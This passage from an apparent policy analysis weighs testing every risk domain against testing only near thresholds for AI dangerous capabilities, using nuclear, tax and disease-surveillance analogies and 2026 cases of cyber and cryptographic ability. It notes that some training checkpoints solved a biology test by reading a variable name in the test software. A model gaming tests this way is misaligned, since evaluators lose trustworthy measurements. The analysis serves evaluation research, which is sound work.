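| A light test first, rather than no test | $27 million | $1.3 million |
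| A deep test straight away, rather than no test | $240 million | $7 million |
| A deep test straight away, rather than a light test first | $1.1 billion | $31 million |

The last row matters because a deep test can be better than no test and still be a poor choice. At 7%, going straight to the experts beats doing nothing once a miss would cost $7 million. But the light test already catches four-fifths of crossings for much less money, so the experts' extra accuracy is worth buying only if a miss would cost more than $31 million.

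These losses are small next to the harms that developers worry about. Suppose a catastrophe that OpenAI would call severe costs $300 billion. An undetected crossing then costs $27 million on average if it has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, and $240 million if the chance is about 1 in 1,250. If money is the only constraint, anyone who thinks the chance is higher than 1 in 1,250 should want a deep test even in a domain with only a 0.2% chance of having crossed.

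If experts are so scarce that each deep test displaces other valuable work, the developer should add the value of that work to the test's price. At an effective price of $5 million per deep test, the light test's break-even loss rises from $27 million to about $165 million at a probability of 0.2%, and from $1.3 million to $9.5 million at 7%. False alarms cause most of the increase at the lower probability, where only about one alarm in 30 is real, compared with more than half at 7%. The scarcity of experts is therefore the strongest economic argument for concentrating tests near capability thresholds.

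The same calculation shows how long the developer can skip a far domain. At the original prices, the light test pays for itself once p exceeds $45,000 ÷ (80% of the loss − $375,000). If a miss would cost $10 million, that threshold is 0.59%. A far domain passes it in the seventh month with steady growth, or in the second month with jumps.

| Cost of an undetected crossing | First month when the light test pays, steady growth | First month when it pays, with jumps |
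|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 12 | 8 |
| $10 million | 7 | 2 |
| $100 million | 6 | 2 |
| $1 billion | 5 | 1 |

If ability grows steadily, making the loss a thousand times larger brings the test forward only from month 12 to month 5. With the loss at $10 million, adding sudden jumps in ability brings the test forward by five months. So people who disagree about how often to test a domain far from its threshold may agree about how bad the harm would be but disagree about whether ability can rise suddenly.

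The table treats each decision separately. It leaves out the chance that a later test would detect the crossing in time, which makes waiting look somewhat worse than it is. It also leaves out the value of a regular series of results for forecasting.

Much also depends on whether the light test catches 80% of crossings. If it catches only 20%, the break-even loss at a 7% chance rises from $1.3 million to $3.6 million, so the test may still be worth buying. But a clean result would then lower the chance of a crossing only from 7% to 6%, compared with 1.6% for the better test.

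So if abilities grow steadily and together, the developer can skip testing a far domain for about half a year and rely on the near domains for warning. If ability in a single domain can jump, the far domain needs a light test at nearly every release. And if the light test misses most threshold crossings, only expert testing can provide much reassurance, and expert testing is scarce.

### An earlier model with a single scale of danger

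*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a more general theoretical model of dangerous capability testing. It places all danger on one scale and spreads tests along it. Each test can detect whether an AI system has reached a particular level, and the estimate of the system's danger is the highest level that any test detects. Tests in the model never raise false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

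The chance of missing a crossing depends on how good the tests are between the threshold and the system's true level. If the detection rate, k, is constant over that stretch, the chance of a miss is e^(−k × distance past the threshold). So a system barely past the threshold is easy to miss, but at least one test is likely to detect a system far past it.

In one illustration, the capability scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. If the detection rate is fairly low at every level, the chance that the crossing is still undetected when the system reaches 10 is just under 10%. If nobody has built good tests for levels above 6, that chance rises to 40%. If nearly all the effort goes into tests above 6, they may eventually catch the crossing, but until then they show little of the system's progress, so the danger can come as a surprise.

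Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the system's current estimated level and harder tests for more severe dangers. They warn that a developer who cares only about the threshold may miss the trend towards it, and may even cut its testing budget because nothing seems to be happening. This is a reason not to put every test near the threshold, though it applies to levels of danger rather than to domains.

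The single scale can't show whether a developer should skip nuclear weapons to spend more time on biology. Bova and colleagues leave open how several kinds of danger are linked, and note that understanding those links would help show what one more test is worth. Their model also leaves out false alarms and the harm from a missed danger, so it can't produce a break-even point like the ones above. They add that its assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly in practice, and that detection rates are hard to work out from published evaluations.

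The five-domain example gives the light test the same 80% chance of catching every crossing, however small. In their model, the chance rises with the size of the crossing, which is more realistic. Suppose the chance is 80% for a domain 10 points over the threshold and follows their formula elsewhere. The test would then catch 96% of domains 20 points over, but only 28% of those 2 points over. After two more months of average growth, a domain that had been 2 points over would be 6 points over, and the chance that the test had caught it would be 62%. Repeating a light test can therefore make up for some of its weakness, provided that the ability keeps growing and the test measures the right thing.

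## What other inspection systems learn from a fixed minimum

Inspectors of nuclear plants, tax returns and infectious disease have spent decades checking places that everyone thinks are safe. Their experience offers evidence about whether this is worthwhile, which invented numbers can't provide. Nuclear inspectors find hidden faults, tax auditors correct the model they use to choose whom to audit, and epidemiologists learn what a normal week looks like so they can recognise an abnormal one. These are all forms of surveillance value, but some apply to AI testing better than others.

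### Baseline inspections of nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000. Every plant gets a baseline of inspections in areas such as fire protection, emergency planning and security. Inspectors grade their findings by colour, from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red. The NRC combines the findings with 17 performance indicators that plant owners submit every quarter, then places each reactor in one of five columns. *No More Fukushimas; No More Fort Calhouns* (2015), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that a reactor in Column 1 gets only the baseline, that the NRC must add inspections as performance declines, and that a reactor in Column 5 has to shut down until its owner fixes the problems.

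This resembles the compromise in AI testing, except that the minimum is much more demanding. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that the baseline took about 2,165 hours per site in 2000 and about 2,000 by early 2026. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* gives a peak near 2,400 hours between those dates.

In September 2009, inspectors made a routine visit to Fort Calhoun, a nuclear plant beside the Missouri River in Nebraska. The plant's flood plan was to pile sandbags on top of its floodgates, but staff couldn't demonstrate this to the inspectors because the tops of the gates were too narrow to hold enough bags (Robles (2012), in *Closure Memorandum*). The NRC issued a yellow finding, its second most serious grade, and estimated a 100% chance of damage to the reactor core in a flood above 1,010 feet. The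 owner's estimates ranged from 19% to 24%. Workers bought more pumps and made new flood plates, and in June 2011 the river surrounded the plant. Lochbaum (2011), in *The NRC In Action*, praised the agency for reducing the risk but did not claim that it had prevented an accident.

The plant's operating record could not have revealed this fault, because the defences had not yet been tested by a flood. Reading the paperwork would have confirmed only that a flood plan existed. AI testers face a similar choice between asking a model about a dangerous task and having it attempt a realistic version of it.

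Fort Calhoun is also strong evidence against trusting a routine minimum. The reactor had shut for refuelling two months before the flood, and it stayed shut for more than two and a half years while its owner fixed other problems, many dating from its construction. Workers tested seven electrical relays, and three failed because of a part that had probably been missing since the plant was built. Inspectors had spent tens of thousands of hours there without finding these faults, and the NRC had repeatedly returned the reactor to lighter oversight while the faults were present.

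Baseline inspections have been more productive in cybersecurity, a newer area. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) reports that two rounds of these inspections since 2022 found hundreds of deficiencies across operating plants. Many may be minor, but the plants' own checks had evidently missed a lot.

### Why the NRC cut its baseline

In July 2025 the NRC told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of the usual average. In February 2026 its staff proposed reducing inspections much further. The table gives the hours per site, averaged over a year.

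| Inspection area | Before | Staff proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Performance indicators, problem-solving and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The five commissioners approved the plan on March 25, with changes described in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). They reduced the main engineering inspection from every year to every three years, and kept a smaller version of a team inspection that the staff had wanted to drop. The final total may therefore differ from 1,245 hours, although NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* still puts the overall cut at 38%.

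Congress and President Trump had pushed the agency to reduce the burden on plant owners, but the staff also had evidence that plants had become safer. Events that could have led to an accident fell by about 60% over 25 years. Since 2020, sudden reactor shutdowns have been about half as frequent as in the programme's first five years. *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* argues that inspection hours had barely changed while performance improved, so the NRC could safely reduce them. This is reasonable, though inspections may have contributed to the improvement.

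Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, gave staff a reason closer to the case for concentrating AI tests. According to Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, he said that inspecting security, radiation protection and emergency planning takes a lot of time and yields few findings, because owners now manage these areas well.

A low number of findings is ambiguous, however, because it also depends on how hard inspectors look. NRC inspectors identified the fewest problems in 2020, when COVID limited inspections, and the number then rose again. The number of problems that became apparent by affecting equipment or operations fluctuated much less. The NRC staff gave most weight to shutdowns and near-accidents, which inspectors don't have to discover. An AI developer seldom has such an independent record for a domain. If it drops a domain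 because earlier tests found nothing, it is relying on a low number of findings, which is weaker evidence.

The NRC staff also noted that without large teams examining a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss hidden faults and be slower to notice that safety is slipping. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*, warned against judging engineering inspections only by how serious their findings are. These inspections measure how close equipment is to failing, so their value becomes clear only when an accident begins and the equipment has to work. An inspection of this type found the sandbag problem at Fort Calhoun. Marzano and Crowell both wanted to keep the inspection annual until the NRC had reviewed the results of the new version. Instead, engineering inspections will fall from an average of 280 hours a year to about 58, according to NRC slides.

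The commissioners also set a higher standard for recording a problem. If a fault reduces a safety margin but the equipment still works, inspectors will generally class it as minor. The owner must still fix it, but the public may no longer see it listed as a finding. An AI developer that published only the results near a capability threshold would hide the same kind of information, because outsiders couldn't see a wide margin shrinking.

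Even after these cuts, the NRC kept every inspection area from the start of the programme, but it reduced the depth and frequency of the minimum inspections. The equivalent for Heron's developer would be replacing some expert sessions with light tests, a much smaller step than leaving three domains untested.

The NRC also waited 25 years before making its deepest cut, and it was inspecting machines that change slowly. A fault from the 1970s was still there decades later, so inspectors who missed it had many more chances to find it. A developer may replace an AI model within months, leaving less time for a second test to catch what the first missed.

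Nuclear inspectors are also independent of the plant's owner, whereas AI developers do much of their own testing. A developer that repeats the same test on every release may repeat the same mistake. The NRC is giving up some of this independence. In April 2026 it revealed that it would phase out the simulated terrorist attacks it had led every three years at every operating reactor, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026).

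### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses its fixed minimum, a random sample of tax returns, to check its judgement about where to look. Most of its audits target returns that seem likely to be wrong. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) put the random sample at about 15,000 returns a year, though the number was falling. The sample includes people from every income group, and auditors check each return almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to train a model that scores other returns for targeted audits. It doesn't train that model on the targeted audits.

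Suppose a tax authority has 10,000 returns from restaurants and 10,000 from landlords, and can audit 200. Its model predicts that restaurants under-report by $5,000 on average and landlords by $500. The model is right about restaurants, but landlords actually under-report by $8,000. If the authority audits 200 restaurants, it will find an average of about $5,000, and the model will look accurate. If it does the same every year, the model will continue to look accurate because no audit tests the estimate for landlords.

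Neither more data of the same kind nor better statistics can make up for never auditing a group. The usual way to correct for uneven sampling is to divide each result by its chance of selection. If the authority audits 180 restaurants and 20 landlords at random, each audited restaurant represents about 56 returns and each audited landlord represents 500. The estimated totals are then about $50 million for restaurants and $80 million for landlords. These estimates are correct on average, though the landlord figure is rough because it comes from only 20 audits. But if landlords have no chance of selection, the calculation requires dividing by zero, and the audits can't be used to check the model's guess of $5 million for all landlords.

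The chances of selection therefore have to be above zero, but they don't have to be equal. Henderson and colleagues tested several ways of choosing audits on IRS data from 2006 to 2014. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted under-reporting brought in a lot of money but gave badly biased estimates for the whole population. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias. They also designed a method that gives riskier returns a higher chance of selection. Its estimates are guaranteed to be right on average and it brings in comparable revenue, but the estimates vary more from one sample to the next.

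Random audits burden honest taxpayers and take up scarce staff time. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that the IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection workforce between fiscal 2024 and 2025.

Targeted audits can at least show that a model selects poor targets. The IRS used a model to select large partnerships to audit, and 33 of the 36 audits it had closed by the end of 2025 led to no change in the return, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *The IRS Is Missing the Biggest Offenders*. The 43 audits still open may turn out differently, and auditors may have missed some complicated evasion. Even if the model did select poorly, those 36 results can't show which other partnerships the IRS should have audited.

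A developer that sends experts only where margins look small has the same blind spot. Random selection would help correct it and give the people whose estimates need checking less say over where experts test.

But a lottery works much less well with five domains than with millions of tax returns. Suppose Heron's developer always gives one of its two deep tests to cyber offence and draws lots for the other, with a 70% chance for biology and 10% for each remaining domain. After ten releases, there is still a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that no expert has examined manipulation.

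The lottery can also catch fewer crossings than a fixed choice of tests. With the crossing rates used earlier, two deep tests in cyber offence and biology catch 20 crossings per 100 releases, while the lottery catches about 17 if the developer's estimates are right. Even if the true chance of a crossing in manipulation is 30% instead of 1%, the lottery catches only about 19. It improves on the fixed tests only if the developer learns from a surprise and moves its experts. At that rate, sending them to manipulation and cyber offence every time would catch 25.

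For a single developer, lightly testing every domain is therefore a better minimum than occasionally testing a randomly chosen domain in depth, and fixed duties like those in the European Code have the same advantage. Random selection makes more sense for a regulator that oversees dozens of models, or for choosing a few hundred tasks from a large pool within one domain.

### Disease surveillance in quiet seasons

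Influenza surveillance depends on clinics that report even when hardly anyone is ill. Each week these clinics, often called sentinel sites, tell health authorities how many patients they saw and how many had flu-like symptoms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets a baseline by taking the average share of visits for flu-like symptoms during quiet weeks in recent seasons and adding two standard deviations. A week above that baseline suggests that something unusual is happening.

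For example, if flu-like illness averages 2% of visits in quiet weeks, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, a threshold two standard deviations above the average is 2.8%. A week at 3.5% would stand out clearly. If clinics reported only when doctors already suspected an outbreak, and those reports averaged 5%, the same 3.5% would look reassuringly low.

Routine sampling can also find something nobody was looking for. In April 2009 the agency identified a new influenza virus in samples from two children in southern California with ordinary flu symptoms. One sample came from a clinic in a border surveillance project, and the other from a study of a new diagnostic device. The virus, which went on to cause a pandemic, was already spreading in Mexico by then, so sampling helped identify the danger, but not at the start.

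Polio surveillance includes a check on whether a clean result is believable. Other conditions also cause sudden paralysis in children, so the World Health Organization expects a working system to find at least one non-polio case a year for every 100,000 children under 15. If a region reports no paralysis, its doctors have probably stopped looking. An AI developer could run a similar check by secretly adding a model it had trained to be manipulative to those it tests. If the light test failed to flag that model, the developer would have little reason to trust the test's clean results. In biology, where training a dangerous model would be risky, the developer could instead train the model in a harmless skill of similar difficulty.

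Developers would find it harder to copy how flu surveillance defines a normal week. Clinics supply figures from many thousands of patients every week, while a developer may have six releases a year. With six results, the true standard deviation could be from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, at 95% confidence. Models also tend to improve from one release to the next, so their scores may never settle at a normal level as flu does each summer. A developer can still notice a large jump but can't set an alarm line as precisely. It also needs a test on which weak models score above zero, because a string of zeros would conceal early progress.

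Epidemiologists can't go back and examine last summer's patients, but a developer that keeps its old models can test them later and fill in the results it skipped. Skipping tests on a quiet release therefore does less harm than skipping surveillance during a quiet flu season. Still, the developer would have to suspect a problem before it went back, and by then people might have been using the dangerous version for months.

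## How often dangerous capabilities appear where they were not expected

Baseline coverage is worthwhile only if AI models sometimes become dangerous in domains where their developers don't expect it. Three cases from 2026 look like evidence that this happens: the hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos models, and the cryptographic weaknesses that the two companies announced on December 5.

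A dangerous capability counts as a surprise here only if it appears in a domain that the developer thought was well below the threshold or wasn't examining at all. An unexpectedly large jump doesn't count if the developer already had experts testing that domain, because concentrating tests near thresholds would have put them there too. By that standard, the three cases are weaker evidence than they first appear. The table adds a fourth case, biology, where testing found roughly what the developer expected.

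| | Astra, cyber offence | Mythos Preview, cyber offence | Cryptography | Astra, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the domain listed? | Yes | Tested, but with no threshold | Not as a domain of its own | Yes |
| How far off did the next threshold seem? | One level up | No threshold to measure from | No threshold to measure from | One level up |
| What revealed the change first? | Internal tests and expert assessments | Signs of general ability during training, then cyber tests | Researchers using a model to attack ciphers | No sharp change |
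| Would a light test have caught it? | Yes | Yes, but not how large it was | Probably not at first | Little to catch |
| Was it a surprise? | No | Only for someone relying on the policy's list | Partly | No |

### Astra's jump in a closely watched domain

Cyber offence was one of the three domains OpenAI tracked, and the company had treated its models as High there, one level below Critical, since February. OpenAI based its August warning about Astra on expert assessments and on tests from the previous few days, and reached its conclusion only the night before the warning.

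The change was easy to detect with light tests. In one of them, SRE-Bench, a model must figure out how a program works without seeing its source code. The programs are privately written to avoid contamination. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test built from recently disclosed flaws only required the model to exploit those flaws, but Astra also found two unknown ones and used them in its attacks.

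OpenAI still needed experts to judge whether Astra had crossed the threshold. The experts gave it a browser to attack and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that this build lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, had Astra attempt 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Even deep tests therefore left room to argue about how well defended a system must be for a break-in to count.

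All this fits concentration well, since experts were testing the domain where the danger appeared. The timing is less reassuring, because the Critical level requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI learned that Astra might be at that level when development was already under way. OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools only after that, as it explained on August 18, when many of the model's workloads were still on hold. Under concentration, experts have to test the right domain and test it often enough.

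### Mythos and the missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. On the same day, the company gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them on its own. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to a limited group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the policy's requirements were not the reason for this decision.

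It couldn't easily have done so, because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber offence. One of the most consequential release decisions of the year concerned a danger outside the company's main list. A developer that took its thresholds from that policy, and sent experts only to domains with a nearby threshold, would have sent no experts to test for cyber offence.

However, the leap occurred in an area Anthropic was already testing. Its 2025 policy had classed cyber operations as an emerging risk under ongoing evaluation, as the Future of Life Institute notes in a comparison of company frameworks, and the company had its own set of cyber tests.

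The first warning came early in training, before the cyber results, when Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable overall. Anthropic was concerned enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before allowing wide internal use.

A light test would have caught those capabilities too, but it would not have shown how far they went. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the hacking puzzles Anthropic used from Cybench, a public benchmark, in every one of ten attempts. That result would set off any sensible trigger for deeper testing, but Anthropic learned how much further the model could go only by trying it on real software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), of Anthropic, write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into attack components and combine those into a complete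 attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, has also tracked AI models' cyber ability since 2023. It started with simple questions in a chat window and has made its tests harder as models improved. It judged Mythos Preview a step up at a time when cyber ability was already improving rapidly.

How the skill arose is a bigger concern for concentrating tests near thresholds. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. A dangerous skill that no one expected could arise in the same way, alongside a useful one. In this case, coding and hacking are so similar that good coding results were an obvious reason to test for hacking. The link between sales training and manipulation in the Heron example is easier to overlook.

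Mythos is therefore a better reason to list more domains than to test every listed domain each time, because either policy would have covered cyber offence if it had been on Anthropic's list.

### Cryptography, the closest thing to a real surprise

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, working separately, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that secure online data. The flaws are in the methods, not in anyone's software, and the companies see no immediate danger to the public. Both companies were testing unreleased models at the time.

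Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Anthropic said on Monday its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers thought the attack impractical. A joint statement later that week announced unrelated weaknesses, which do not affect those newer standards.

Neither company lists cryptography as a risk domain. It fits loosely under cyber offence, but a developer could test a model on hundreds of software flaws without giving it a cipher. The companies test for cryptographic ability before release, but they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the ability first showed up in a routine test or in a deliberate search by researchers.

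By December, though, the companies had good reason to look. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that Mythos Preview had developed. One was on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that had survived two years of expert review. It cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The other was on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, in a weakened form with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attack.

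Neither attack threatened any system in use, but Anthropic warned that researchers should start planning for a model that finds a weakness with immediate consequences. The December announcement went further in a direction the company had already described, so it hardly counts as a surprise.

The July result is a stronger example of an unexpected capability. A year earlier, language models could not attack even the most basic ciphers, and no framework required anyone to check whether that had changed. Anthropic's researchers discovered the ability through ordinary security work. After Mythos Preview found programming errors in cryptographic software, they tested whether it could also find flaws in the algorithms. The ability was therefore outside the list of required tests, but close to a domain that experts were already studying.

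An automated test that posed the problem once and scored the reply would probably have missed this capability. In the first runs on AES, the model made little effort. One run ended with the report that "it found nothing because there's nothing easy to find". A researcher then told the model that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting, and it reorganised its search to look for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three more substantive messages, mostly telling the model not to switch to easier targets. The model then found the central idea of the attack.

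Anthropic has since worked with academics to build CryptanalysisBench, a light test that makes it easy to evaluate other models on many ciphers. But it followed exploratory work that cost about $100,000 in computing for each of the two attacks. This is a problem for baseline coverage as well as for concentration, because a developer can't include an ability in its minimum set of tests until somebody knows roughly how to measure it.

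### Biology and the appearance of a jump

Astra did not improve as sharply in biology as it did in hacking. OpenAI already treated its models as High in biology, so it used four tests to check whether Astra was approaching Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat. Astra did not pass the threshold on any of them. In one test, the model has to predict which variants of a virus shell will package successfully, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Astra scored 0.528 and Sol scored 0.529, both below the threshold of 0.600.

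Anthropic judged Mythos Preview more capable in biology than earlier models, but not by enough to change its overall assessment of the risk. It later concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace rare experts.

Apparent jumps in some of OpenAI's biology scores show why reports of unexpected capabilities need strict checking. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 38 correctly, but OpenAI counts refusals as successes, so its adjusted score was 54 out of 60, or 90%. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the largest increases mostly to its safety training. In another test, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some versions of the model from partway through training worked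 this out from a variable name in the test software, and OpenAI is retiring the test.

A developer that ran only light tests could easily have mistaken either effect for a dangerous new ability. Such a mistake takes up some expert time, but a list of "surprises" based on raw scores would overstate how common real surprises are.

### What a quiet year can show

In none of these cases did a model suddenly reach the threshold in a listed domain where earlier models had been far below it, which is the kind of jump baseline coverage is best suited to catch. This favours concentrating tests near thresholds, but only slightly, because a developer can report such a jump only if it tests the domain. OpenAI guarantees no test for nuclear weapons, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists manipulation, so the companies might not know if a model's capabilities had jumped in one of those domains.

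Even thorough testing would take years to show how often sudden jumps in capability occur. The worked example assumed a 2% chance each month of a jump in any one domain, which made skipping far domains much riskier. If that rate is right, a developer that tests three far domains for a year, well enough to notice every jump, has a 48% chance of seeing none (0.98³⁶, for 36 domain-months). It could therefore easily see no jumps in a year even if they are common enough to justify testing nearly every release.

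To rule out a 2% rate with 95% confidence, the developer would need 149 domain-months without a jump, which would take just over four years. Five developers could rule it out in ten months by pooling their results, but only if jumps at one company were independent of jumps at the others. They may not be, since two companies separately found the cryptographic weaknesses within a few months of each other.

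### Whether one general score can replace domain tests

If abilities in different domains rise together, a developer could track a single measure of general ability and test individual domains much less. Anthropic introduced such a measure with Mythos Preview, adapting a method from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The measure combines results from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks into one score for each model.

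The method, called item response theory, comes from the design of exams. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so that a model's expected result depends on how its ability compares with the benchmark's difficulty. In the simplest version, the expected share of correct answers is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

If a model's ability rises from 2 to 3, its expected result rises from 50% to 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2, and from 27% to 50% on one with a difficulty of 3. Expected results rise on every benchmark because the formula gives each model only one ability score. A model that improves greatly at hacking and not at all at virology doesn't fit the formula, and its single score doesn't show the difference.

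The general score did reflect Mythos Preview's improvement. Anthropic found that the recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the recent period began. The uncertainty is large, partly because few benchmarks are hard enough for a model this capable. Anthropic is most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths. This is a serious weakness for predicting danger in a particular domain, because a score based mainly on coding and mathematics could rise or fall without revealing much about biology.

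Anthropic designed the score to detect acceleration, not to predict results in each domain. Comparing a model with its replacement in each domain is a more direct check. The table does this for Sol and Astra, using tests from OpenAI's report. Where OpenAI tested two versions of Astra, the table gives both scores.

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Understanding programs without source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
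| Cyber offence | Breaking out of restricted software environments | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| Cyber offence | Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |
| Biology | Predicting how virus shells package | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Biology | Predicting how mutations change a protein | 0.30 | 0.35 and 0.40 |
| Biology | Predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells | 0.43 | 0.42 and 0.45 |
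| Biology | SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |

The tests use different scales and the figures cover only one pair of models from one company, so they can't establish a correlation. They show that results in two domains can diverge sharply in a single release. The pattern was different again for AI self-improvement, where Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, a meaningful improvement on Sol, but the company still rated it below High.

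In the worked example, unusually fast growth in cyber offence was the trigger for testing other domains. Here, that trigger would have led experts to test biology and find little change, which is a tolerable mistake. It would be dangerous to miss a leap in biology because cyber offence and the general score stayed on trend. These results don't show how often such leaps happen, but they give a developer little reason to assume they can't.

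Astra did improve on some biology tasks. When SecureBio had models rebuild biological AI systems from published papers, Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. This is largely a programming task. Abilities that depend on the same skill, such as writing code or working alone for long periods, may therefore rise together more than abilities that could cause the same kind of harm. If so, a developer could use coding results to anticipate hacking ability but would still need separate tests for laboratory knowledge or persuasion.

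A general score is most useful for deciding when to look for dangerous capabilities. Signs of general ability led Anthropic to review Mythos Preview before wide internal use. Those signs came before the cyber results, but Anthropic couldn't tell from them which domain would cause trouble.

### Dangers on no list

Better tests of listed risk domains do not address dangers that nobody has listed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, examined how companies prepare for such dangers. They scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations and reasons for each score.

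Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyber offence, and did not define a process for detecting new threats. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

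The study measures written commitments, and its authors acknowledge that these may not match what companies do in practice. Anthropic's policy, for example, did not require anyone to look for mathematical flaws in ciphers, but the company's researchers found some anyway. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a company is missing new dangers, but it does mean that outsiders can't count on the company to keep looking, especially when its researchers are busy. Several companies have also revised their frameworks since the study.

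The Future of Life Institute's comparison of 2025 frameworks describes how companies committed to looking for new risks. OpenAI pointed to red-teaming and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security problems. Both are good at finding new weaknesses in a company's systems but are not designed to find new kinds of harm. Google promised to keep assessing whether other domains could pose severe risks. Meta had the most specific process. It would hold workshops where experts try to identify new catastrophic outcomes, then design tests for any they find. The institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

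Workshops can add dangers to a list, but only those that somebody can imagine. The open-ended testing in the European Code goes further because testers may notice something they weren't looking for. Baseline coverage does not in itself include either method. A fixed minimum guarantees that somebody asks the listed questions every time, but a developer could meet it for years without asking a new one.

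A developer that wants to find unlisted dangers must therefore set aside expert time to explore, whichever policy it follows for the listed ones. Checking results may take up much of that time. Mythos Preview took about a week to develop its attack on AES, but two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, took nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

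## What happened to domains that were dropped or tested by proxy

OpenAI tested how persuasive its models were until April 2025. It judges how much a model could help with chemical weapons by testing the model's biology capabilities, and it does not guarantee a capability test for nuclear weapons. These cases are limited as natural experiments in concentrating tests near thresholds, because a wide margin below the threshold was rarely the reason for the decision.

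### OpenAI's five criteria

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a domain only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can describe how a frontier model would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
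- **Net new:** people could not already do this, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

None of these criteria depends on how close current models are to causing the harm, so the list can include domains where models are far from that point and omit domains where they are near it. Under the second criterion, a danger can also drop off the list because nobody knows how to measure it.

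OpenAI uses the term "research categories" for domains that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet all five of its criteria. For these domains, it promises to study how the harm might happen, develop tests and share summaries where it can, but it doesn't promise to test every release.

In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI split its old "model autonomy" category into three. It made self-improvement a tracked category and the other two parts (working for long periods without direction, and surviving and replicating independently) research categories. Nuclear and radiological weapons also became a research category. Persuasion became neither a tracked nor a research category.

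### Persuasion had the highest rating

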